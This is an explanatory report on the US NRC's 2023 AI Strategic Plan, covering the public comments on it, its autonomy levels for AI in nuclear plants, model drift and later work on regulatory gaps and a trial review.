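# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan, Fiscal Years 2023–2027 (NUREG-2261)

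## Why did the NRC write an AI plan, and what did public comment change?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and other civilian uses of radioactive material. Congress created it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and it took over licensing and regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. In a notice about its plans for AI, the NRC (2022) describes its mission as giving "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, promoting the common defense and security, and protecting the environment.

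In May 2023 the NRC published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261) to prepare its staff to review the nuclear industry's uses of artificial intelligence. The plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, which run from October 2022 through September 2027. In September 2025 the NRC issued another AI Strategic Plan, about the agency's own use of AI, so this report calls NUREG-2261 "the 2023 plan."

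The NRC wrote the 2023 plan because it heard at public workshops in 2021 that the industry was already investigating AI and could start deploying it soon. Some of those uses might need the agency's approval, and they might involve kinds of algorithms that its staff had never reviewed.

### A plan that binds no licensee

The 2023 plan is part of NUREG, a series in which the NRC publishes technical reports, conference proceedings, brochures and collections of legal decisions. The NRC explains in the plan's front matter that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. The plan therefore imposes no requirements on companies that hold a licence (licensees) or are asking for one (applicants).

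The plan is also not regulatory guidance, meaning NRC documents that describe acceptable ways to meet its rules or tell staff how to review and inspect. Companies rely on guidance because it shows them what reviewers will accept. The NRC repeated this point about the plan in its *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* ("the comment table"), which lists 105 numbered comments on the draft with a reply to each. Some commenters worried about what would follow the plan. Marty Murphy of Curtiss-Wright Scientech, a supplier to the industry, asked how the NRC would control new staff positions on uses of AI that need no approval, since those positions could reach plants through inspection procedures. The NRC pointed to its existing process for challenging new agency positions and did not change the text.

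The plan defines AI as a machine-based system that is not limited to "defined results and scenarios" and can imitate how people perceive, think, plan, learn, communicate or act physically. Such a system can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, given objectives that people set. Staff adapted the wording from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition covers machine learning, deep learning and natural language processing. DataRobot, an AI software company, thought the definition was too narrow because it did not mention forecasting from time series or learning from unlabelled data. The NRC replied that the definition was broad enough to cover both, applied only to the plan, and might change with experience.

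The plan's purpose is staff readiness to review the use of AI in NRC-regulated activities, such as operating a reactor, which are subject to the agency's rules, approval or inspection. The NRC set five goals, in order of priority:

1. **Ensure readiness for regulatory decision-making.** Staff will work out whether guidance, inspection procedures or rules need to change for AI, and supply what is missing.
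2. **Establish an organizational framework.** An internal steering committee and a staff network will coordinate the work across the agency's offices.
3. **Strengthen and expand partnerships.** The NRC will exchange information with the industry, other federal agencies and foreign counterparts, partly to learn what companies intend to do.
4. **Cultivate an AI-proficient workforce.** The agency will recruit, train and keep people who can evaluate AI.
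5. **Pursue use cases.** Staff will try AI out in specific situations, so that they have hands-on experience before they judge someone else's system.

The NRC calls Goal 1 the "ultimate outcome", and the other four goals are preparation for it. The NRC will count Goal 1 as met if it provides guidance and tools "as needed", so it could succeed by writing very little new guidance if staff found the existing documents adequate.

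### From workshops to final text

The groundwork began in fiscal year 2021, when staff searched the agency's existing projects for work that counted as AI. On 21 April 2021 the NRC published a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) asking the public about the role of AI tools in commercial nuclear power operations. Workshops followed in June, August and November. In February 2022 the agency issued NUREG/CR-7294, a study of how far AI and machine learning had come in operating nuclear plants. Edward Chen, who commented on the draft plan as a private individual, quoted a passage from the study on how the "black box" nature of machine learning makes it hard to satisfy NRC requirements. The NRC answered that the passage concerned one application, safety and risk analysis, and did not examine the agency's requirements in detail.

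Five members of the NRC's research office prepared the draft *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which came out for comment in June 2022. In a Federal Register notice on 5 July, the NRC asked for improvements to the plan, goals to add or modify, AI activities it should know about, and likely difficulties in reviewing AI. It held a two-hour online meeting on 3 August, closed the comment period on 19 August, and published the final version on 31 May 2023.

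In slides from before the draft, NRC staff planned to finish the text only after receiving feedback from both the public and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the standing body of experts that advises the Commission on reactor safety. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a subcommittee briefing on the agency's "AI Strategic Activities" for 16 November 2022. The committee issued no formal opinion on the plan that year, according to the list of its letters in the NRC's *ACRS 2022 Letter Reports*. The full committee did not take up the plan at its next meeting either, according to the NRC's *Summary Report* (2023), and had not put it on the agenda for February 2023. If members advised staff on the draft in 2022, they did so at the briefing. Two of the committee's subcommittees returned to the subject on 15 November 2023, six months after the plan was published, for what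 the agenda from the NRC (2023) describes as an information briefing on carrying it out.

### Who commented

The NRC received seven written submissions in addition to remarks at the August meeting, according to its notice on the final *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). Staff divided the submissions and remarks into 105 comments.

| Commenter | Description | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) | Trade association of the nuclear industry | 33 |
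| Gunnison Consulting Group | Consulting firm | 19 |
| Edward Chen | Individual | 17 |
| Virginia Tech National Security Institute | University institute | 9 |
| X-energy | Reactor developer | 6 |
| DataRobot | AI software company | 6 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | National laboratory | 3 |
| Rob De La Espriella | Individual, former NRC inspector | 3 |
| Westinghouse | Reactor supplier | 2 |
| NuclearN.ai | AI software supplier | 2 |
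| Dan Solitz | Individual | 2 |
| Oklo | Reactor developer | 1 |
| Curtiss-Wright Scientech | Supplier | 1 |
| Defense News | News outlet | 1 |

These counts reflect how much people said more than how important their points were. Staff split each letter into separate points and usually counted a point twice if someone made it both aloud and in writing. Chen's 17 comments all come from one letter, mostly about how a predictive model loses accuracy as the reactor ages.

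No company that operates US nuclear plants commented in its own name; NEI spoke for them. No environmental group, nuclear watchdog, state government or trade union took part. The only commenters from the general public were three individuals, one of whom, De La Espriella, had worked for the NRC. He supported the plan, though he thought it "a little late", and wanted an equally ambitious effort to protect inspectors' critical thinking from over-reliance on AI. Solitz had been made nervous by seeing a particle-board factory turn a safety check over to relays. He asked whether the NRC had in mind software that would calculate how a reactor's fuel was depleting and withdraw the control rods to compensate. When he asked for a range of likely uses, the NRC referred him to the 2021 workshops and offered no examples of its own.

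### What the NRC changed

Going by the agency's replies, somewhat more than half of the comments led to no change in the plan. Most of the rest led to the same addition, a table of fifteen technical topics that reviewers may have to assess. The other changes were mostly to wording, though some of them were important.

The clearest change is in the vision statement. In the draft, the NRC aimed to keep pace with innovation "to ensure the safe and secure use of AI". NEI objected that licensees ensure safety at their plants, while the regulator oversees and verifies, and it proposed "enable" instead. The NRC settled on "allow for the safe and secure use of AI" and added "when appropriate". The new verb leaves primary responsibility with the licensee, as NEI wanted, and "when appropriate" leaves room for the NRC to refuse. But "ensure" remains in the executive summary, foreword and conclusion,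 and NRC staff still used it for the vision in slides announcing that the final plan was complete.

The agency also removed most of the plan's references to time. The draft defined three periods for actions, short-term (under one year), mid-term (one to three years) and long-term (three to five years), to guide budgets and staffing. NEI asked what the actions were and when the periods would begin. Staff had not assigned any actions to the periods, and they deleted all three. They also changed the draft's expectation that applications involving AI might arrive "in the next five years" to "in the next few years". NEI had also asked for the order and timing of the work, but the NRC declined, saying that "granular schedule details" did not belong in a high-level document. The NRC did give dates later in 2023, in a separate project plan, and described them as current estimates.

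The draft's diagram of AI included robotic process automation, software that does repetitive tasks by following rules a person has written. The NRC removed it after DataRobot pointed out that such software doesn't learn from data or make predictions. Brian Golchert of Westinghouse asked whether engineers who use AI to design a component, but test the component in the traditional way, must submit the AI as well. In response, staff added "design" alongside operation to the uses that might need approval, but left his question for later.

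A few edits weakened commitments, but the comment table doesn't record them as changes. In the draft, the NRC wrote that it "will engage the nuclear industry" on pilot studies, which "will help" to identify problems. NEI inferred that the agency was counting on these studies and warned that nobody could predict their timing. The NRC disagreed, quoting the plan to show that it was only "planning to investigate" pilots that "may help". Those phrases come from the final version, not the draft NEI had read, yet the NRC ended the same reply by stating that the comment led to no changes.

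### Guidance first, or applications first?

NEI's most consequential argument was that guidance should come before applications. At the August meeting its representative, James Slider, reported that without clear guidance companies were "unlikely to tackle AI applications that require NRC review". They would instead practise on business processes such as the corrective action program, which a plant uses to track and fix its own problems. Golchert feared that regulators would ask for too much, demanding so many extra models and uncertainty studies that they would "what if us to death" and make the tools uneconomic. Slider wanted guidance soon, but he too asked for rules that would not kill the technology "in the crib".

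NEI said in its written comments that operating plants were unlikely to be ready to submit licence applications involving AI within the plan's period. This forecast complicates the case for issuing guidance quickly, because NEI gave reasons for the wait that guidance would not remove. Plant owners wanted experience with AI outside safety functions first, they still had systems and data to digitize, and they differed in how much business risk they would accept. NEI based the forecast on conversations with a cross-section of plant representatives and called it "highly uncertain". It was even less sure about developers of new reactors, some of whom might use AI as much as they could from the start, while others might avoid it to keep their first licensing review simple.

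The NRC's budget gave it its own reason to watch for applications. Betancourt's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Activities*, a set of slides from before the draft, listed among future challenges that the agency's internal AI budget was "predicated on emergent industry applications". If the NRC funded its preparation according to demand while companies held back until it was prepared, it could wait a long time. NEI raised a version of this problem when it asked how the plan would change if the first application from an operating plant was more than five years off. The NRC replied that the plan would not change, because the work did not depend on an application arriving at any particular time. Staff would set timelines for guidance while carrying out the plan.

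NEI also asked when the NRC would be ready to review an application with an AI component. The NRC replied that staff were "currently capable" of doing so and that the plan was meant to keep them capable. But elsewhere in the comment table, it told Chen that it had not reviewed any application in which a model continues to learn during operation. It also said it needed "significant regulatory research" before it could decide on an approach to maintaining models after deployment and detecting inputs unlike their training data. Staff could accept an application and assess it under the existing rules, but on some of the hardest points they had not yet worked out what to ask for. Companies deciding whether to apply therefore still faced much the same uncertainty Slider had described.

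NEI warned that a review lasting one or two years would hold back tools that change faster than that. The NRC replied that this would not happen if companies submitted high-quality applications. NEI also asked the NRC to waive fees until AI reviews became routine, and then to charge a fixed price or cap the fees. The NRC answered that the law requires it to recover approximately all of its annual budget, apart from some excluded activities, and that companies could request waivers case by case under the existing fee rules. Gunnison Consulting Group proposed an outside advisory board with members from industry, research and standards bodies. The NRC said it had no current plans to create one and pointed to its public meetings and workshops instead.

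NEI also asked for measures of success for Goal 1, and suggested that staff carry out a trial review of a test case and report how much effort it took. Both steps would have helped outsiders check the NRC's claim to be ready. The NRC put them off, promising to develop objectives and milestones once the plan was final and to discuss any need for test cases in later public meetings.

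## How does the plan classify AI systems, and what would reviewers examine?

The 2023 plan sorts uses of AI by autonomy, meaning how much a system decides and does without people. The NRC set out five provisional levels, which it called "notional". It said that systems at higher levels rely less on human intervention or oversight and therefore "may require greater regulatory scrutiny".

### Five levels of autonomy

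| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Could it affect plant safety, security or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People, or equipment that follows fixed rules | People or that equipment | Not stated |
| 1: Insight | People, assisted by a machine | People, or software that automates business tasks | No |
| 2: Collaboration | People, who vet the AI's recommendations | People | Yes |
| 3: Operation | AI, supervised by people | AI | Yes |
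| 4: Fully autonomous | AI, without human intervention | AI | Yes |

The NRC had only Levels 1 to 4 in its draft and added Level 0 in the final version.

Levels 1 and 2 of the scale differ in whether a mistake could affect the plant, and people make the decisions at both. From Level 2 upwards, the levels differ in how much people do. An AI system that ordered office supplies by itself would therefore be at Level 1, along with tools that only give advice.

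A plant can be highly automated and still be at Level 0. The NRC defines automation as a system that acts on a specific task by rules fixed in advance, and gives a reactor protection system as an example. Engineers set limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the system trips (shuts down) the reactor when a reading passes a limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A reviewer can look up a protection system's limits and test readings on either side of them, but a trained model may have no list of limits to check.

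These definitions leave a gap. Suppose engineers kept the fixed shutdown action but let a trained model choose when to take it. Training would determine when the system acts but not what it does, so it would be neither automation nor autonomy. Dennis (2023), the NRC's project manager for the plan, offered a different definition at a workshop four months after publication. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* describes autonomy as capabilities that let a system respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. This definition depends on what the system can do and doesn't mention training.

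The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the plan. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them from a reactor's core raises its power and inserting them lowers it. Imagine software trained on a reactor's operating records:

- **Level 1:** The software charts past rod movements for an engineering report. Nobody uses the charts to run the reactor.
- **Level 2:** The software recommends withdrawing one group of rods slightly. An operator checks the advice against a separate calculation and moves the rods.
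- **Level 3:** The software decides on the movement and carries it out, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- **Level 4:** The software moves the rods and adapts its strategy as the fuel ages, without relying on anyone to watch.

Software can change level without any change to its code. If operators began consulting the Level 1 charts before moving rods, the charts could affect control of the plant, and the software would belong at Level 2.

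### Criticism of the scale

NEI objected that the levels seemed to set the NRC's involvement by autonomy alone. It said software for forward-looking modelling might need close review even at a low level of autonomy. In the comment table, the NRC agreed that the scale focused on autonomy and said the levels might evolve. It also revised the plan, promising to consider "multiple criteria" when deciding how closely to regulate each level.

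The NRC didn't name the criteria. The new wording still ties the agency's involvement to a system's level, although NEI's example suggests that two systems at the same level may need different treatment.

An NRC working group formed in May 2023 took up the question, and Dennis presented eight characteristics that September:

- how much the use of AI matters for safety
- how autonomous the system is
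- whether outsiders could influence it
- how well people understand how it works
- how often its developers update it
- whether it supports a regulated activity
- what kind of regulatory approval it needs
- how common this use of AI is

Dennis showed each characteristic as a range between two extremes, such as a locked model and a continuously updated one. He marked no thresholds on the ranges and gave no rule for combining them. But the list answers NEI's main point by separating safety significance from autonomy. In a joint paper on principles for AI, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators also categorize AI by both autonomy and the significance of a failure (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024).

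A second criticism concerned the word "could" in the descriptions of Levels 2 to 4, which cover AI that "could affect" safety, security or control. Bradley Fox of NuclearN.ai, an AI software supplier, said that inspectors had interpreted the word in many ways during his years in engineering. His company already had a product in use that he placed at Level 1, but he warned that someone could argue that almost any plant software might affect safety, even a search tool or AI for the corrective action program. If the corrective action AI gave a report on a faulty pump too low a priority, for example, the repair might come late.

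NEI also asked for something more specific than "could". The NRC agreed with Fox that clear guidance would help and disagreed with NEI, but it told both that it was keeping the word because it could not yet say which applications might need approval, or which of their features might affect safety. The vagueness does little harm while the levels impose no duties. It would matter much more if the NRC based requirements on them, because the line between Levels 1 and 2 would then determine which everyday tools needed attention. The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* left it to a later task to develop the technical basis for treating the levels differently.

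Ross Moore of the reactor developer Oklo thought that Level 4 blended automation with AI. He argued that a process can run without people and without AI, and that the NRC already has rules for automation. The NRC agreed that the two concepts differ but made no change, because Level 4 refers specifically to AI and a footnote in the draft already explained the distinction. Level 4's full description does begin "Fully autonomous AI", but its short label, "Machine decision-making with no human intervention", would fit a reactor protection system just as well. The scale now includes such systems at Level 0, although the NRC didn't present this as a response to Moore.

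AI-assisted design is also hard to classify. Westinghouse's Brian Golchert asked about it, and the NRC left the question for later. He associated such design with Level 1. In his view, if engineers test the finished component in the traditional way, "it doesn't matter how I got to that point". But Level 1 covers only AI that would not affect safety, and a flawed component could. Under the plan's wording, AI that helps design a safety component seems closer to Level 2.

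Golchert still has a good argument for not submitting the AI, because a physical test gives evidence that doesn't depend on the software. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test covers. An optimization program may find an unusual design with weaknesses that existing tests don't check for, because engineers developed those tests from experience with conventional designs. Dennis listed the difference between AI for reactor design and AI for autonomous control as one of the things the NRC still had to consider.

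Ian Davis of X-energy, another reactor developer, expected companies to propose AI as a way to reduce events that operators cause, partly by removing people from the process. Regulators would then have to decide whether to trust the person or the machine more, so he wanted ways to measure the trustworthiness of both. His colleague Clevin Canales asked how the NRC would prepare to make that comparison at Levels 3 and 4, "given that neither can be perfect". The NRC promised to consider trustworthiness in the interaction between people and machines, but it didn't change the plan. Their comments show a limit of the scale, since a higher level means less human involvement but not always more danger.

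### Fifteen technical considerations

The NRC doesn't define the fifteen topics that reviewers may have to assess, even in the plan's glossary, so the descriptions below follow ordinary usage. The last column shows which topics were in the draft and whose comments led the NRC to add the others.

| Group | Consideration | What it concerns | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities of the system | Explainability | How well people can understand why the system produced an output | Draft |
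| | Trustworthiness | Whether people have good reason to rely on the system | Draft |
| | Bias | Systematic errors, often from unrepresentative training data | Draft |
| | Robustness | Performance with noisy, faulty or unusual inputs | Draft |
| | Ethics | Whether the use is fair and someone is accountable for it | Draft |
| | Security | Whether outsiders could tamper with the model, data or code | Draft |
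| Evidence | Risk analysis | What could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious | Draft (as "risks"); Chen |
| | Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether the system meets its specification and does its intended job | Chen, Cody |
| | Assurance processes | How developers support their claims about the system | Cody |
| Data | Data quality, quantity, applicability and uncertainty | Whether the data are good enough for the task | Chen, Gunnison |
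| Change in service | Data drift | Changes over time in the data that reach the model | Chen |
| | Fielded performance degradation | Loss of accuracy after deployment | Chen, Cody, DataRobot |
| | Domain adaptation | Adjusting a model to conditions unlike those of its training | Cody |
| | Model maintenance | Monitoring, retraining and recalibrating the model | Chen, Cody, DataRobot, NuclearN.ai |
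| | Life cycle management | Control of the system from development to retirement | Chen, Cody, DataRobot, NuclearN.ai |

The draft listed eight items, mostly desirable qualities of an AI system. The NRC kept seven, changing "risks" to "risk analysis", and dropped "technical readiness" without explaining why. The eight items it added concern data, testing and what happens to a system over its working life. They overlap. For example, data drift can degrade performance, and model maintenance is a way to respond.

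In *Some issues in the Assurability of safety-critical digital systems*, Eskins (2024), an NRC computer engineer giving a personal view, describes assurance more exactly as a claim supported by sound, valid evidence under stated assumptions and conditions. A developer who claimed that a model accurately predicts fuel temperature would therefore have to specify the operating conditions in which the claim holds.

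The plan names these properties but sets no thresholds or tests for them. It doesn't specify how well an operator must understand a Level 2 recommendation, or how much accuracy a model may lose before its owner must retrain it. The NRC declined to exclude any kind of model. Gunnison Consulting Group advised against "black box" models, whose workings people can't readily inspect, because investigators need to find out why a failure happened. The NRC acknowledged the drawbacks but replied that it had to be ready to evaluate any application.

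The agency left both the method for assessing the fifteen items and its review of gaps in existing rules to later tasks. In February 2025 it was still working out what companies would need to show "to prove AI is safe and secure enough", as Dennis put it in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

### Why a model can pass its tests and then fail

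The NRC made most of the additions in response to two commenters who worried about changes after deployment. Edward Chen described a hypothetical model that predicts the temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel and is highly accurate when the plant starts using it. But a reactor's physics changes over its life, and the training data capture only some of those changes. The model could gradually lose accuracy and eventually mislead operators.

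Conditions can also change suddenly, for example when the plant refuels, a sensor deteriorates or power changes quickly. Chen doubted that developers could solve the problem by collecting data on every possible state. The dataset would be expensive and unmanageable, and would depend on strong assumptions about how systems fail. He also argued that a neural network becomes less accurate as it has to cover more scenarios.

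Chen compared three ways to run a model under changing conditions. A locked model has fixed parameters, so reviewers can check it once and anticipate its outputs, but Chen thought it was certain to become irrelevant over time. Developers can instead issue a new locked version when conditions have changed enough, after checking it against a benchmark. Operators may then not know which version to trust if the two disagree. The third option is to let the model keep learning during operation, within built-in limits. Chen called this "incredibly dangerous" because developers can rarely write limits that work in every situation.

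The NRC agreed that a locked model could lose accuracy but said this doesn't always happen. That seems right, because a locked model becomes outdated only if the relationship it has learned changes. A model that reads the needle on a photographed gauge might work for years, while one that predicts fuel temperature might not. The NRC also objected that Chen was judging the model without the system around it. Conventional equipment could, for instance, block a dangerous action that a model recommended, though this would only limit the harm from a bad prediction, not make the prediction more accurate.

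Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute questioned the usual way of testing models. Developers typically train a model on part of their data and score it on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so a good score shows that the model can handle similar data, but not that it will work in the conditions it meets in operation. For example, a model trained on data from a reactor's first two years might score well on randomly chosen days from those years and still do badly in the fifth.

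Cody also pointed out that testing a model by itself can miss its effects on the larger system. He wanted tests throughout a model's life, with plans for retraining and eventually retiring it. He thought assurance should cover the engineering processes behind a model as well as the trained model itself. He suggested that the NRC consider more than autonomy when it sets levels, including whether a system's surroundings change and whether it learns while in use. Even routine maintenance could matter if tightening a part changed the data that reached the model.

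To support his case, Cody cited the "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning theory, which he took to suggest that no single model can be best in all conditions. These theorems concern performance across all possible problems, so they don't prove that a particular model will fail in a particular reactor. His simpler argument, that a model that fits the old conditions closely will probably fit new ones less well, is stronger. Cody conceded that nuclear plants are tightly constrained and advised the NRC to find out how much variation to expect and where it would come from.

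### Detecting unfamiliar data

Chen mainly proposed out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far a new input lies from a model's training data, so that users can treat the output with caution when the input is unfamiliar. He considered this essential because, he claimed, models typically lose 30–40% of their accuracy between training and real use. His comment, as the NRC reproduced it, gives no source for the figure. The NRC declined to include such detection in the plan, but it added data drift and performance degradation to the list partly in response.

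Chen gave the Mahalanobis distance as one possible measure. For a single reading, it is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the training average. For several readings, it also takes into account how they normally vary together. With two readings, the distance D is given by

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the readings differ from their averages, and r is the correlation between them.

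In an invented example, two sensors measure the temperature of the same pipe. In the training data, each sensor averages 300 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their correlation is 0.9.

- **Both sensors read 304 °C.** Here a = 2 and b = 2, so D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 and D ≈ 2.1.
- **One sensor reads 304 °C and the other 296 °C.** Here a = 2 and b = −2, so D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 and D ≈ 8.9.

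Each reading is only two standard deviations from average, so checking each sensor separately would treat the two cases alike. The Mahalanobis distance is larger in the second case because the sensors normally rise and fall together. One of them may have failed, and a sensor fault is among the sudden changes Chen described.

This method detects unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones that lead to wrong predictions. If the fuel had aged so that the same pipe temperature now corresponded to a different fuel temperature, the readings would look normal but the prediction would be wrong. Someone must also choose the distance that triggers a warning. A limit of 3 would catch the disagreement between the sensors, but a limit of 10 would miss it.

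## How far has the NRC prepared to regulate AI in nuclear facilities?

By December 2026 the NRC had checked its existing rules against possible uses of AI and agreed general principles with the Canadian and British regulators. As far as its public pages show, it had not issued guidance on what evidence a company must provide about an AI system.

The NRC's project plan divides the five goals into dated tasks. Goal 1, readiness for regulatory decisions, has five of them.

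| Task | Planned result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: Assess gaps in existing rules | Final report by September 2024 | Published in October 2024 |
| 1.2: Survey AI standards | Final report by June 2025 | No public record found |
| 1.3: Develop a safety and security evaluation framework | Final report by September 2025 | No final framework found; a related trial review had reached a draft report |
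| 1.4: Collect companies' plans for AI | Collection by September 2024, use in budgets by March 2025 | No public record found |
| 1.5: Develop a technical basis for regulating autonomous operation | Draft report by June 2026, final by December 2026 | No public record found |

The NRC set dates for the studies but not for putting their results into guidance or regulations, which is the last step of Tasks 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. It warned that this step might come after fiscal year 2027, when the plan ends.

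The list of accomplishments on the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* web page of November 2025 includes the gap assessment but nothing from the other four tasks. Contractors may have done some of that work and sent the NRC reports that it hasn't published. Some dates may also have moved, since the agency revised the project plan in 2024.

The NRC meant to use the company plans collected under Task 1.4 to set budgets, forecast hiring and choose pilot studies, so the task matters beyond Goal 1. It considered public meetings as one way to collect the plans, so its workshops may have replaced a formal survey.

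### What the gap assessment found

The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research contractor, carried out the gap assessment, which the NRC began in June 2023. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 of its regulatory guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the institute started with the guides because they are often more detailed. It asked three questions about each one:

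- Could a company use AI for something the guide covers?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow this?
- Does the guide give adequate help in evaluating the AI?

The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The examples in the table below follow the magazine's account, except those for manual actions, computations and periodic testing, which are illustrations.

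| Category | Potential gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person acts | An operator compares two gauges, which software could do |
| Special computations | The guide gives too little help in judging AI calculations | A model trained on experiments predicts when boiling will stop cooling the fuel properly |
| Tests before and during start-up | The list of systems to test may omit AI | AI in a safety system needs tests of what happens when it malfunctions |
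| Habitable control rooms | The guide protects people, who may be absent from an autonomous plant | Recommendations could focus on protecting equipment instead |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do recurring checks | Software watches a valve continuously, replacing a quarterly test |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guide suits AI as well as other software but may need additions | Developers may have to show that training data cover enough plant conditions |
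| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals | A language model keeps track of rules and writes reports |
| Training and human factors | Operators' duties may change when AI runs equipment | Operators may need a switch to take back control |

Periodic testing is the largest category. The regulations conflict with AI less often than the guides do. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it, and they generally don't prescribe a method of calculation.

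The institute found two exceptions for calculations. One is modelling the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water if a reactor loses its normal coolant. The other is modelling fracture toughness, a material's resistance to cracking. The regulations require physics-based models for both, so a model that only learned patterns from data probably wouldn't qualify, however accurate it was.

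The NRC describes its existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, which is fair if it means that few rules prevent AI's use. But the institute also asked whether the guides help people evaluate AI, and found that they generally don't for computations. A company may therefore be free to propose an AI model but not know what to submit, much the same difficulty that NEI's James Slider described in 2022.

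The institute thought it more practical to write new guides on shared problems than to add AI to each existing guide. It recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and how to test and document computations. It also recommended a pilot program and a review of other agencies' work. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible sources of ideas.

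The institute's advice on fail-safe design includes detecting inputs that differ greatly from the training data. Edward Chen had asked for this in his comments on the draft plan, and the NRC had declined to include it.

### How the NRC responded

An NRC working group considered the recommendations and compared nine options for responding to them. Dennis (2025) presented its conclusions in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, eleven months after the assessment came out. The group preferred five types of document, ranging from a desk guide that staff could largely write themselves to one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It considered four options less desirable: new regulations, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus standards, and changing nothing.

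The low ranking of "changing nothing" means that staff saw a need for more than the existing framework. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have difficulty telling whether a submission is complete. The group's doubts about standards also fit the gap assessment, which found no widely accepted AI standards and little practical advice in the existing ones. In this respect, the assessment covered part of Task 1.2.

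The group recommended that each subject area choose its own document rather than share one, starting with areas where companies' plans were already known, such as online monitoring or cybersecurity. This lets the NRC avoid writing guidance for uses that may never arise, but the resulting documents may treat common problems, such as data quality, differently. Dennis also asked companies whether they wanted the NRC to write the guidance or preferred to take the lead themselves.

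In November 2025 the NRC promised to "further develop the regulatory framework" for AI over the next twelve months. A year later, it still described updates to its guidance as "potential".

The agency has done more on condition monitoring, which uses sensor data to find deteriorating equipment before it fails. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists five NRC research reports on the subject between October 2024 and February 2026. The latest explores how to match regulatory scrutiny to four factors:

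- how much the equipment matters to risk
- whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts
- what could follow from a mistake or malfunction
- how well proven the technology is

NRC staff are developing a possible framework for judging machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes. It covers autonomy, reliability and explainability. These factors are more specific than the "multiple criteria" the NRC promised to consider in the 2023 plan, although they apply only to monitoring.

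### A trial review

In 2022, NEI suggested that the NRC carry out a trial review. The agency put off the question but later took part in a similar exercise. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise, in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock safety submission and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it.

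The submission concerned software that looks for faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. The software compares sensor readings with a physics-based model of the system. When the two differ, it ranks the possible causes by combining the symptoms with how likely each fault seemed beforehand.

Sandia first used a checklist to decide whether the submission was ready for review. It had four levels each for performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For transparency, the lowest level was a black box and the highest was a system of which users had an accurate mental model. Evaluators then examined safety and asked how Argonne had divided its data between training and testing, what would happen if someone removed a faulty sensor, and when the software would need recalibration.

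They also asked how to set the prior probabilities. These matter because, by Bayes' rule, the relative probability of each cause is its prior probability multiplied by the chance that it would produce the observed symptoms. In a hypothetical example, one temperature reading departs from the model, and the cause is either a bad sensor, which would produce these symptoms with probability 0.9, or a blockage, which would do so with probability 0.1.

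- **Priors of 2% for a bad sensor and 1% for a blockage:** The products are 0.018 and 0.001, so a bad sensor is 18 times as likely.
- **Priors of 0.1% and 5%:** The products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so a blockage is more than five times as likely.

The readings are identical in both cases, but a maintenance team would look for different faults.

The exercise gives reviewers useful questions but no threshold for acceptance. Vilim and colleagues left it to future work to derive the required accuracy from a system's effect on safety. Their software was also fairly easy to assess, because it relied on a physical model and produced diagnoses for people to consider. A neural network that controlled equipment would be harder to assess.

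The team expected to publish its report in early 2026 and presented a draft at an NRC symposium that March. The NRC's main AI pages of November 2026 don't mention a final version. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a comparable project that included a mock safety case for AI in real-time plant monitoring, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

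### Principles shared with Canada and Britain

The one clear product of Goal 3, on partnerships, was a paper on AI principles with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The three regulators had cooperated informally on new technologies since March 2022, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. They published the paper on 5 September 2024, ahead of the December deadline. It was the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector, according to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

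Besides autonomy and the seriousness of a failure, the CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) considers whether people have time to check the AI. When AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, people have time to check its output, and the regulators call for a robust check. There may be no time when AI controls or protects a reactor, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the harm.

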